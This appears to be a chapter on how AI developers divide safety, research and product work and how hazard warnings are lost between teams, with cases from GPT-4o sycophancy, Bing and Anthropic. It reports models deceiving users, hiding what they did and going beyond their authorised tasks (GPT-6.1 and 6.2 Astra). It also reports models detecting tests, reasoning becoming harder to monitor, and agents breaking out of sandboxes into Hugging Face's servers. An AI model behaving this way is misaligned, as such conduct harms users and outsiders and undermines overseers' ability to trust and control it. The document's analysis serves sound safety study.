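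The entry on AGI Readiness comes from NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, and the entry on Mission Alignment comes from Gizmodo. Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026.

That same month, OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who would take a new role as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

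The practical reason Chen gave in his memo was that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever, because OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner after training. A separate safety organization that takes three weeks to review each model is a much bigger obstacle when the company releases models every month than when it releases them every six months.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, quotes a spokesperson who said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

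In both accounts, each subject has a different leader, so part of the dispute is about what counts as a team. The part that matters for safety is whether anyone compares the subjects. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. A model that is fairly good at hacking and at AI research, but below the level of concern in each, might still be able to break into a computing cluster and use it to train another model. A team that looks at all the evidence together has a chance of noticing this. Under OpenAI's arrangement, Jain could notice it, as could leaders who talk to each other regularly, but it is easier to miss.

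### Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google once tried to work without a firm boundary between research and engineering. In *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (2012), Alfred Spector, Peter Norvig and Slav Petrov, who worked there, described how a single team would typically explore a research idea, write production or near-production code from the beginning, and then help run the resulting service. They argued that this long involvement removed most of the risk of transferring technology from researchers to engineers. This is contextual ambidexterity within a team, and it keeps the people who discovered a problem close to the customers it might affect.

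DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, kept considerable distance from Google's products. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another research group, to form Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. During 2024 Google also moved its Responsible AI teams and the Gemini app team into the new unit. This put research, a major product and much of the safety work under one executive, while Search and Cloud, which also use Gemini models, stayed in other divisions. Staff who learn of a hazard might therefore tell the Gemini app team through colleagues who share a boss, but they would have to go outside Google DeepMind to tell the Search team.

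Anthropic has safety researchers in its research organization, where alignment and interpretability teams study the models their colleagues train. A safeguards team works on protections for models in use. In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, also became the Responsible Scaling Officer, which made him responsible both for advancing the science and for ensuring that the company followed its policy on dangerous capabilities. In January 2026 Anthropic expanded a group called Labs to build experimental products, and left established products to a separate organization. This is a standard example of structural ambidexterity, though it separates new products from established ones rather than research from product.

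Meta has moved its research laboratory, FAIR, several times. Yann LeCun founded it in 2013 to do open, long-term research. In 2022 Meta put it in the division that makes virtual-reality headsets, and in 2024 brought it closer to the group that built generative AI products. In August 2025 Meta divided its AI work among four groups: TBD Lab for the largest models, FAIR for longer-term research, a group for products and applied research, and one for infrastructure. Two months later it cut about 600 jobs across its AI groups, but none in TBD Lab. An idea from FAIR might have to pass through TBD Lab before reaching a product team, so this arrangement has more boundaries than Google's did in 2012.

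| Developer and date | How it divided the work | Closest design |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | One team often took an idea from research to a running service | Contextual |
| Google, 2024 | Google DeepMind did research and ran the Gemini app, and other divisions ran other products | Structural, with a large product inside the research unit |
| Meta, August 2025 | Separate groups for large models, long-term research, products and infrastructure | Structural |
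| Anthropic, January 2026 | Research, established products and experimental products in separate groups | Structural |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Research under Chen, applied work under Brockman | Structural |

None of these companies uses temporal switching by design. OpenAI stopped some research for days or weeks in 2026, but only in response to incidents. Every recent arrangement in the table is mostly structural, so the label "structural" cannot explain why one developer might be safer than another. Where a company puts its safety staff and how much influence they have may explain more.

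### How the resources divide

Outsiders know little about how much computing power goes to each kind of work. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and about $2 billion to serving customers. Most of the research spending went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of released models.

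By this measure, OpenAI was spending about two and a half times as much on research as on operations, which suggests that its products had not crowded out exploration. But the figure does not separate research on making models more capable from research on how they might fail, and the latter could be a very small share. The estimate is also old for a company that has grown so quickly, so the split between research and operations may have changed a great deal.

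Figures for safety staff are even less reliable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained by that August. This is one former employee's count, and it depends on whose work he included. He described the departures as people individually giving up, so a chart of the company's teams might not have shown the loss of nearly half of these staff.

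### Safety staff inside research

A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model can find a problem while there is still time to change the training. Tomek Korbak, formerly of OpenAI, helped investigate why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter he wrote with Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies. Someone who saw only the finished model could measure that change but would have much more trouble tracing it to a step in training.

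Researchers are also more likely to listen to safety staff who work within research and understand their training methods than to an inspector with a checklist, as Texas Tech's inspectors found. Chen said that integration would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The problem with the July reorganization is that the executive responsible for research progress also becomes responsible for objections to it. The safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, according to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Suppose a safety team wants to delay a training run by two weeks and the team that planned the run objects. If safety and research had separate heads, the disagreement might go to Altman, who would hear both sides. Under the new arrangement, Glaese or Chen can settle it, and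 Altman might never learn of it.

Someone always has to weigh delay against risk, and a research chief who understands the evidence may do it better than a chief executive who doesn't. But Chen's performance presumably depends on producing better models, and he can see a two-week delay much more clearly than an accident that did not happen. NASA's managers faced the same temptation to avoid delay with the space station. An integrated safety team therefore needs a way to take a disagreement past its own boss without harming anyone's career.

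### Safety staff inside product

Product teams learn things that laboratory tests can't show, because customers connect a model to odd software, give it unclear instructions, and try to get around its restrictions. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who also runs a robotics company, told Fortune that specialized robotics companies still have an advantage over the big AI laboratories because their robots already work in places such as factories, and that experience helps them adapt. Experience with products in use probably helps safety work too, since staff who read incident reports every day will know which failures are common and which safeguards customers find so annoying that they turn them off.

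Meta moved toward placing safety staff in product groups in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team and sent most of the members to its generative AI product group. This arrangement can work well against misuse, since people who run a service can detect and block suspicious accounts.

Safety staff who work in a product group get the model late, when they can put classifiers around it or restrict its tools but usually cannot retrain it. The company judges their managers by launches, customers and revenue, and a publicly promised launch date is hard to move. The dangerous parts of research may also be over before these staff get involved. OpenAI's agents were undergoing tests and had no customers when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a safety team that worked only on products might have had no reason to monitor them.

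### Safety staff independent of both

People who do not depend on research or product managers can object more freely. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, said he left in 2024 partly to be less biased. Companies can also set up independent oversight internally. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about dangerous capabilities, the company's leaders decide, and the board committee can reverse their decisions.

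But independent reviewers depend on the company for nearly everything they know, and they cannot object to something they never hear about. The terms of their access therefore matter, as OpenAI's new program for outside assessors shows. Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a reprint of an NPR story, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI named four organizations whose staff would become embedded assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

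Apollo Research, one of the four, said that assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some restrictions are sensible, because an outsider with access to every message could leak security details or trade secrets. But an employee who wants to report something awkward about a manager probably won't want the company involved from the start.

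The best work by outsiders has relied on the developer's own staff. METR, an organization that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was its main technical contact at OpenAI. Investigators with a contact on staff can ask better questions because the contact knows where the relevant logs are and what their labels mean.

These positions suit different tasks, so a large developer has little reason to choose only one. Researchers are best placed to find a hazard during training, and product staff to see how customers run into it. Deciding whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead requires someone whose job does not depend on the answer. OpenAI has some people in each position, but the July 2026 merger left the main safety teams within its management dependent on the head of research. Much of the independent judgment must therefore come from the board committee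 and from outsiders, who see less than the staff do.

### What an organization chart cannot show

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals required no reorganization, but the three wrote in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal until that week. They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, all of which they described as responsible for overseeing safety.

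Korbak and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only in conversation and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

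Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI usually keeps employment matters private, which protects the people involved, but even if its account is correct, their colleagues may not know which conversation was improper. A cautious engineer might then avoid outside testers altogether. OpenAI says it encourages spirited internal debate and close work with independent organizations. A clear written rule about what staff may tell those organizations would make this claim more credible.

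Fear would also cause harm that March's simulation omits, because the simulation uses everyone's beliefs directly, while real employees can keep a correct belief to themselves. Their silence is as bad for the company as if they had changed their minds, and a manager who sees only agreement can't tell which has happened.

The chart also doesn't show how well people know their jobs and each other. In August, Axios relayed a Wired report that OpenAI's alignment teams were going through a messy reorganization just as the company's models were escaping from sandboxes. During a reorganization, a new reporting line may exist on paper for weeks before anyone is sure whom to call. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Korbak had been the contact for METR. OpenAI can fill both posts, but their successors will still have to learn which colleagues answer an urgent message at night.

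## How knowledge of a hazard is lost between research and release

A company can lose knowledge of a hazard without firing anyone or hiding anything. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for how dividing work and shortening reports as they move up an organization can keep people from understanding a danger their colleagues know about. Before the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had studied the rubber seals in its boosters at length, but managers at each higher level of review saw a shorter presentation. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. The NASA officials with final authority never heard about the dispute.

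At an AI developer, an odd result may have to pass from the researcher who noticed it to an evaluation lead, a release review, a product team and the people who monitor the model in use. Knowledge of the result can disappear in at least five ways. Vaughan did not write about AI, and sorting the cases this way is an interpretation. A single case often fits more than one row.

| How the knowledge disappears | What one team knows | What the next team gets | Example |
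|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody formally records a doubt | The model seems wrong in a way that is hard to define | Nothing that it has to answer | GPT-4o, 2025 |
| A score replaces the finding | Which people or situations go badly | An average | GPT-4o's trial with users, 2025 |
| Tests differ from use | A result that holds under test conditions | A claim about the product | Claude, 2025 |
| Two teams use a word differently | A narrow result | A broad reassurance | "Safety" at OpenAI, 2025 |
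| Nobody owns the problem afterwards | A hazard, and perhaps a remedy | Information that is nobody's job to use | Bing, 2023 |

### Why sending a report may not be enough

Management scholar Paul Carlile distinguished three tasks people face when they share knowledge across a boundary. His article *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) drew on how the styling, engine, climate control and safety groups designed a new car.

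Transfer is enough when both groups use the same terms in the same way and one only has to get the information to the other. Translation is necessary when they interpret the same information differently and have to work out what it means for each other's jobs. Transformation, the hardest task, is necessary when their interests conflict and at least one group has to give up something it knows how to do or has invested in. Carlile argued that the harder tasks become necessary as a situation becomes more novel, and that groups may keep using a shared vocabulary that no longer covers what matters.

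The UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra attacked outside targets much less often when its instructions explicitly ruled out the internet. Acting on this finding could involve all three tasks. Emailing the result to a product team is transfer. Someone then has to translate it into advice about the instructions that customers write for their agents. If the advice means rewriting the product's default instructions and missing a launch date, the product team has to change its plans, and clear writing won't remove that disruption.

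### Doubts without a number

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The sycophancy came from changes that had each looked like improvements. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

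Some staff noticed the problem before the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update, and one known internally as HH did best in trials with users. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised people extravagantly.

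The two accounts differ on how clearly staff raised concerns about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. These statements could both be true if the discussion never entered the formal test record, so that nobody deciding on the release had to respond to it.

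The people who decided to release the update knew at least that some testers were uneasy. OpenAI says it considered withholding the update because of these "subjective flags" but went ahead since the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. In Carlile's terms, the warning crossed the boundary in some form but did not change the plan.

Something similar had happened on the night before the Challenger launch. When managers asked Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the boosters' manufacturer, to quantify his concern about the seals, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". An experienced person may recognize a pattern well before having enough data to prove it, and a review that accepts only measured evidence will tend to discard that knowledge.

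Listening to testers is harder than it seems in hindsight, though. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, notes that strange models are common during development, that testers struggle to identify what is wrong with them, and that relying on testers' judgment feels risky. It estimates that OpenAI could check hundreds of other signals before release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and outsiders don't know how often testers had disliked a version that turned out fine. If testers complained about every update, ignoring them was more reasonable than it looks now.

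The company acted quickly once the model was in use. It watched early reactions for two days, changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The testers could not have produced the volume of complaints that customers made that weekend, which was too large to treat as a matter of taste.

### A score in place of a finding

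OpenAI's trial with users was an A/B test, in which some people get the new version, others keep the old one, and staff compare the results. The company looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These are all averages over many people, so they can hide serious harm to a few.

A rough calculation shows how an A/B test can miss harm to a small group of users. In August 2025 OpenAI's safety staff analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. But suppose an A/B test has 10,000 participants with the same rate of symptoms, so about seven people have them. If the new version made all seven worse and they all switched from approving to disapproving, overall approval would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, too little to distinguish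 from ordinary variation. Approval might even rise, because people with delusions may like a chatbot that agrees with them.

The ratings caused a second problem because OpenAI had also used them in training. It trained the model partly to win users' approval, then evaluated it partly by whether users approved. An evaluation that shares a weakness with the training will miss that weakness, however many people take part.

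Scores also influenced how OpenAI fixed the problem. The company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, even though Altman had said that the last couple of updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. It could measure those gains precisely but had no comparable test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

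The consequences may have been grave. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters cannot tell from such cases what would have happened without the chatbot, and the cases were not limited to the few days when HH was in use, but they show the kind of outcome that an approval rating could leave out.

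Companies need scores because no release committee can read every test conversation, and scores let them compare one version with the next. Knowledge of a hazard is lost when reviewers receive only the score. If the reviewers of HH had received five of its most flattering replies along with its approval rating, they might have seen what the testers meant.

### Tests that differ from use

An accurate test result can still mislead the next team if people use the model under different conditions. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that serve Anthropic's Claude models made some of the models' answers worse, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company's evaluations failed to catch the problem.

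The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Starting on August 5, it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers distributed traffic unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a person's follow-up messages to the same server as the first.

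The second fault was a configuration error on one type of hardware. It occasionally gave high probability to text that should have been very unlikely, so someone who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

The third fault had a longer history. A language model writes by calculating probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut could return completely wrong results, but only for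 certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the errors could disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic's usual checks, which included benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial releases to a small group, missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The company said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

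No researcher knew about the shortcut's fault, so better communication within Anthropic would not have passed on a warning about it. Similarly, the owners of T2 Laboratories had never discovered the second reaction in their process before the explosion there. But the limit on an earlier result was lost at Anthropic. Evaluations of Claude applied only to a model running correctly, and from August 5 some customers were using one that wasn't.

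Developers may also deliberately test safety and capability under different conditions. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, and its capability assessments at the highest. Each choice makes sense, because most people use the low settings and the company wants to know the most a model can do. But neither set of results covers safety behavior at the highest settings, which customers who pay for long reasoning will encounter. A product manager who reads "passed its safety evaluations" would have to know about the settings to notice the gap.

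In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The people in the most trouble often talked to ChatGPT for many hours, so a test of single questions would have measured the safeguards where they worked best.

### One word with two meanings

Software engineers usually use "performance" to mean speed, while data scientists usually use it to mean accuracy. People tend to discover this misunderstanding quickly. Such a misunderstanding is more dangerous when both sides find the word reassuring and neither asks what the other means.

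In April 2025, employees at OpenAI did not all mean the same thing by "safety". The company's safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do direct harm and with answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI reviewed personality separately and less formally, as part of model behavior. Some of its researchers were meanwhile studying mirroring, in which a chatbot copies a person's mood, and emotional reliance, in which it becomes a substitute for other people. They would presumably have considered an excessively agreeable chatbot a safety problem, but OpenAI admits that their research was not yet part of its deployment process. HH could therefore pass every safety evaluation while behaving in a way that some employees would have called unsafe.

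Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 he began measuring how often people used the product, and that some colleagues objected. Researchers cared whether a demonstration was impressive and asked why it would matter if people used it. Their disagreement is a small example of the difference between exploration and exploitation. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important standard. OpenAI's spokesperson said people return to ChatGPT because they find it useful.

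In the fall of 2024, a group of OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or unhappy people may use it more, so this correlation does not prove that heavy use caused the harm. Still, a researcher who knew of it could see a rise in daily use as a reason to investigate while a product manager saw good news, and sending both of them the same chart would not reveal that disagreement.

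In its May 2025 response, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it had only indirect measurements or testers' judgments and the A/B test looked good. This went beyond translation to what Carlile called transformation, because it changes who can stop a launch.

### Nobody responsible after the transfer

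Microsoft began offering a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. The chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model, which both companies later confirmed was an early version of GPT-4. Within days people were publishing conversations in which the chatbot made threats, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

Microsoft gave its own explanation after a week, in a post called *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into replying in a tone Microsoft had not intended. Very long sessions could also confuse the model about which question it was answering. Two days later, Microsoft limited people to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, then relaxed the limits over the following weeks.

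This handoff was between two companies. OpenAI had trained the model and knew the most about how it tended to behave. Microsoft had connected it to a search engine, written its instructions and chosen its users, so only Microsoft could fully test the combination. Both had reasons to study how the chatbot behaved after 15 questions, and each might have assumed the other had done so.

OpenAI does seem to have passed information about the hazard to Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against integrating the model too quickly, because reducing its inaccurate and bizarre answers would take more time, and that Microsoft went ahead. If so, the main problem was that nobody was obliged to act on the warning. A user had also complained about rude replies from a test version on a public Microsoft support forum in November 2022. A support forum is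 a poor place to report a hazard, because the people who answer questions there usually have no say over a launch.

The episode led to a discussion within OpenAI about misaligned models and how they might manipulate people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Two and a half years later, the company acknowledged problems with long conversations in ChatGPT. The causes may well have differed, because the models were different. But Microsoft had publicly identified long sessions as a risk in 2023, so anyone responsible for tracking such lessons would have had a reason to test for it in every later chatbot.

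OpenAI had an even older warning. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, worried about emotionally vulnerable people who used Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. She tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that some replies contained disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. These steps dealt with only one customer and one type of use. By early 2025 far more vulnerable people were using OpenAI's own product, but its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Krueger said that some of the harm had been foreseen.

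No one may be responsible for information that comes from customers, either. When complaints about Claude jumped on August 29, 2025, Anthropic did not at first connect them with a change to its traffic that day, and it had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation by restricting when engineers could look at customers' conversations. That restriction protects people and is worth some delay, but it makes a good system for voluntary reports more important.

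### Interviews with machine-learning teams

Cases that become public are usually the worst ones, so they cannot show how common these problems are. For the best-known field study of the boundary, *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022), Nadia Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organizations. They identified three points where data scientists and software engineers had to work together closely: agreeing on what the model should do, supplying its data, and fitting the finished model into a product.

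Most of the difficulties concerned communication, documentation, engineering or process. Interviewees described vague requirements, thin documentation and unclear responsibility for testing a model once it was part of a product. The last two correspond closely to unrecorded doubts and problems with no one responsible for them. The researchers found both in many kinds of organization, mostly where no accident had drawn attention to them.

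The study is now partly out of date because Nahar and her colleagues did their interviews before ChatGPT existed, when a typical team trained a small model to make one kind of prediction. A requirement such as "flag 95% of fraudulent payments" may be hard to agree on, but it describes a single task. Nobody can write a comparable requirement for everything a general-purpose chatbot might say.

Later research has turned to large language models, but mostly at companies that use them. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), by Nahar and another group of colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses from people at Microsoft who were building language models into products, and catalogues the quality assurance methods their teams were trying. Few comparable academic studies come from inside the companies that train the most capable models. The Times' interviews at OpenAI involved about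 as many people as the 2022 study, but the reporters were investigating a known failure and many of their sources were anonymous, so this kind of evidence can't show how often a warning gets through.

### How five transfers wear down a warning

Suppose a warning must pass through five transfers, each with an independent 90% chance of success. It arrives with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. At 80% per transfer, the probability falls to about 33%. For nine warnings in ten to arrive, each transfer would have to succeed about 98% of the time. The percentages are only illustrative, but the example shows that a company can lose many warnings even when every team is fairly reliable.

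The assumption of independence is doubtful, because whatever threatens a warning at one transfer usually threatens it at the next. A doubt without data is easy to dismiss at every stage, and all the teams rush at once as a launch date approaches. Suppose half of all warnings come with good measurements and always get through, while the other half are vague and survive each transfer with probability 0.8. The average survival rate at the first transfer is still 90%. About 66% of warnings arrive overall, compared with 59% under independence, but the company loses two-thirds of the vague ones and none of the others. Managers who remember how many well-supported warnings reached them would then greatly overestimate how well the system works.

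Additional routes help less than they seem to for the same reason. Two independent routes that each deliver a warning 59% of the time would together deliver it about 83% of the time. But three of OpenAI's four kinds of check on GPT-4o (offline evaluations, safety evaluations and an A/B test) lacked a good measure of sycophancy, so their favorable results were not three separate pieces of evidence against the testers' judgment.

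A warning can also change as people pass it on. "Some testers think the model flatters people in distress" might become "some testers dislike the new tone". This calculation would count that warning as having arrived, even though it no longer mentions the hazard. Decision-makers can also overrule a warning that reaches them intact, as happened with GPT-4o and perhaps Bing.

### What model cards and system cards carry

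Developers have a standard document for passing on knowledge about a model, the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It briefly describes the model's intended uses and how the developer tested it, including on what data and for which groups of people, and gives caveats and recommendations. A system card usually also covers the safeguards and the product around the model.

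System cards have grown very detailed. GPT-6 Astra's has sections on whether the model respects warnings, deceives users or communicates with other agents when it shouldn't, and on how well people can monitor its reasoning. Perhaps most usefully, a card gives each test a name and a result, so staff can run the same test on the next model and see whether the hazard has grown.

Developers now also write cards for smaller changes. In April 2025 OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and its release notes said too little. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update to two existing models, covers mental health, attempts to get around safeguards, and deception. Later that month OpenAI documented another model in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An addendum saves work, but to get the whole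 picture, readers have to combine two documents about different models.

The card format conveys test results much better than doubts. A card has a place for the result of each test that staff ran, but usually none for a test they wanted to run or for a colleague's opinion that the model felt wrong. If OpenAI had written a full card for HH, it might have contained only good results. Cards also rarely record who argued against a release, how the company weighed the objection, or who is responsible for each remaining problem.

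Part of the difficulty is that one document has several audiences. Outside researchers want evidence, the public wants to know whether a product is safe, and a product engineer wants to know which setting to avoid. A company also can't publish details that would help attackers, and it has a commercial interest in how the document reads, so an internal version could be more candid.

A system card may also come too late, when the model is already in use. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, five weeks after Microsoft put an early version of the model into Bing. Microsoft presumably had private information from OpenAI, but outsiders who might have recognized a problem did not have that information.

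### A release that test findings stopped

In September 2026, test results did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, but on September 28 it announced that it was shelving the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

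Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of Safety Systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work. Moon (2026) attributed a similar account to the New York Times in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

The hazard was closely related to something customers wanted. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had been trying to reduce "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. A persistent model is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should ask permission. A product team that counted only completed tasks could have recorded that behavior as an improvement.

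This finding had several advantages over the doubts about GPT-4o. It came from tests that measured the behavior, so nobody had to rely on a feeling to argue the case. OpenAI had also committed in May 2025 to treating deception as a possible reason to block a launch. And the person responsible for safety could explain the decision publicly by citing a standard the model had failed to meet.

Circumstances also made it easier to stop the launch. OpenAI had disclosed a series of security incidents that summer, and only days earlier it had stopped training its most capable models after one of them got out of its isolated network. Mint reports that this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but releasing a model that tended to exceed its authority would still have been hard to defend that week. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the same results would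 have stopped a launch in a quieter month.

The finding may have influenced how OpenAI tested later models. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, the tests for deceiving users concerned coding and a broken search tool. The October card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna added a section called "Blocker Deception", which also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The name suggests a test of whether a model admits that something prevented it from finishing a task. OpenAI may have planned the test for other reasons, but adding such a test is how a company could make sure that the next team looks for a hazard the last one found.

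Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, after canceling its predecessor to establish stronger safeguards. The new model still had a version of the old problem. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's summary that the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed even more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested.

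This time the public learned of the hazard, and OpenAI released the model anyway. That could be a sound decision if GPT-6.2 Astra omits obstacles much less often than GPT-6.1 Astra did, or if the new safeguards catch most of the cases that matter. But OpenAI's summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with the canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers cannot tell from it whether the model improved enough to meet the September standard or OpenAI changed the standard.

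## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and the hazards of research work

An AI model can harm outsiders even if its developer never releases it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release gate could not have caught the problem.

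The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also collected passwords and access keys, and downloaded private code. The Vietnamese newspaper SGGP reported in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* that Hugging Face had confirmed the agents reached five customer datasets.

OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its own customers' data or how its products worked. The case may also have exposed a gap in the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that European rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames for the incident.

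### Seven weeks of warning signs

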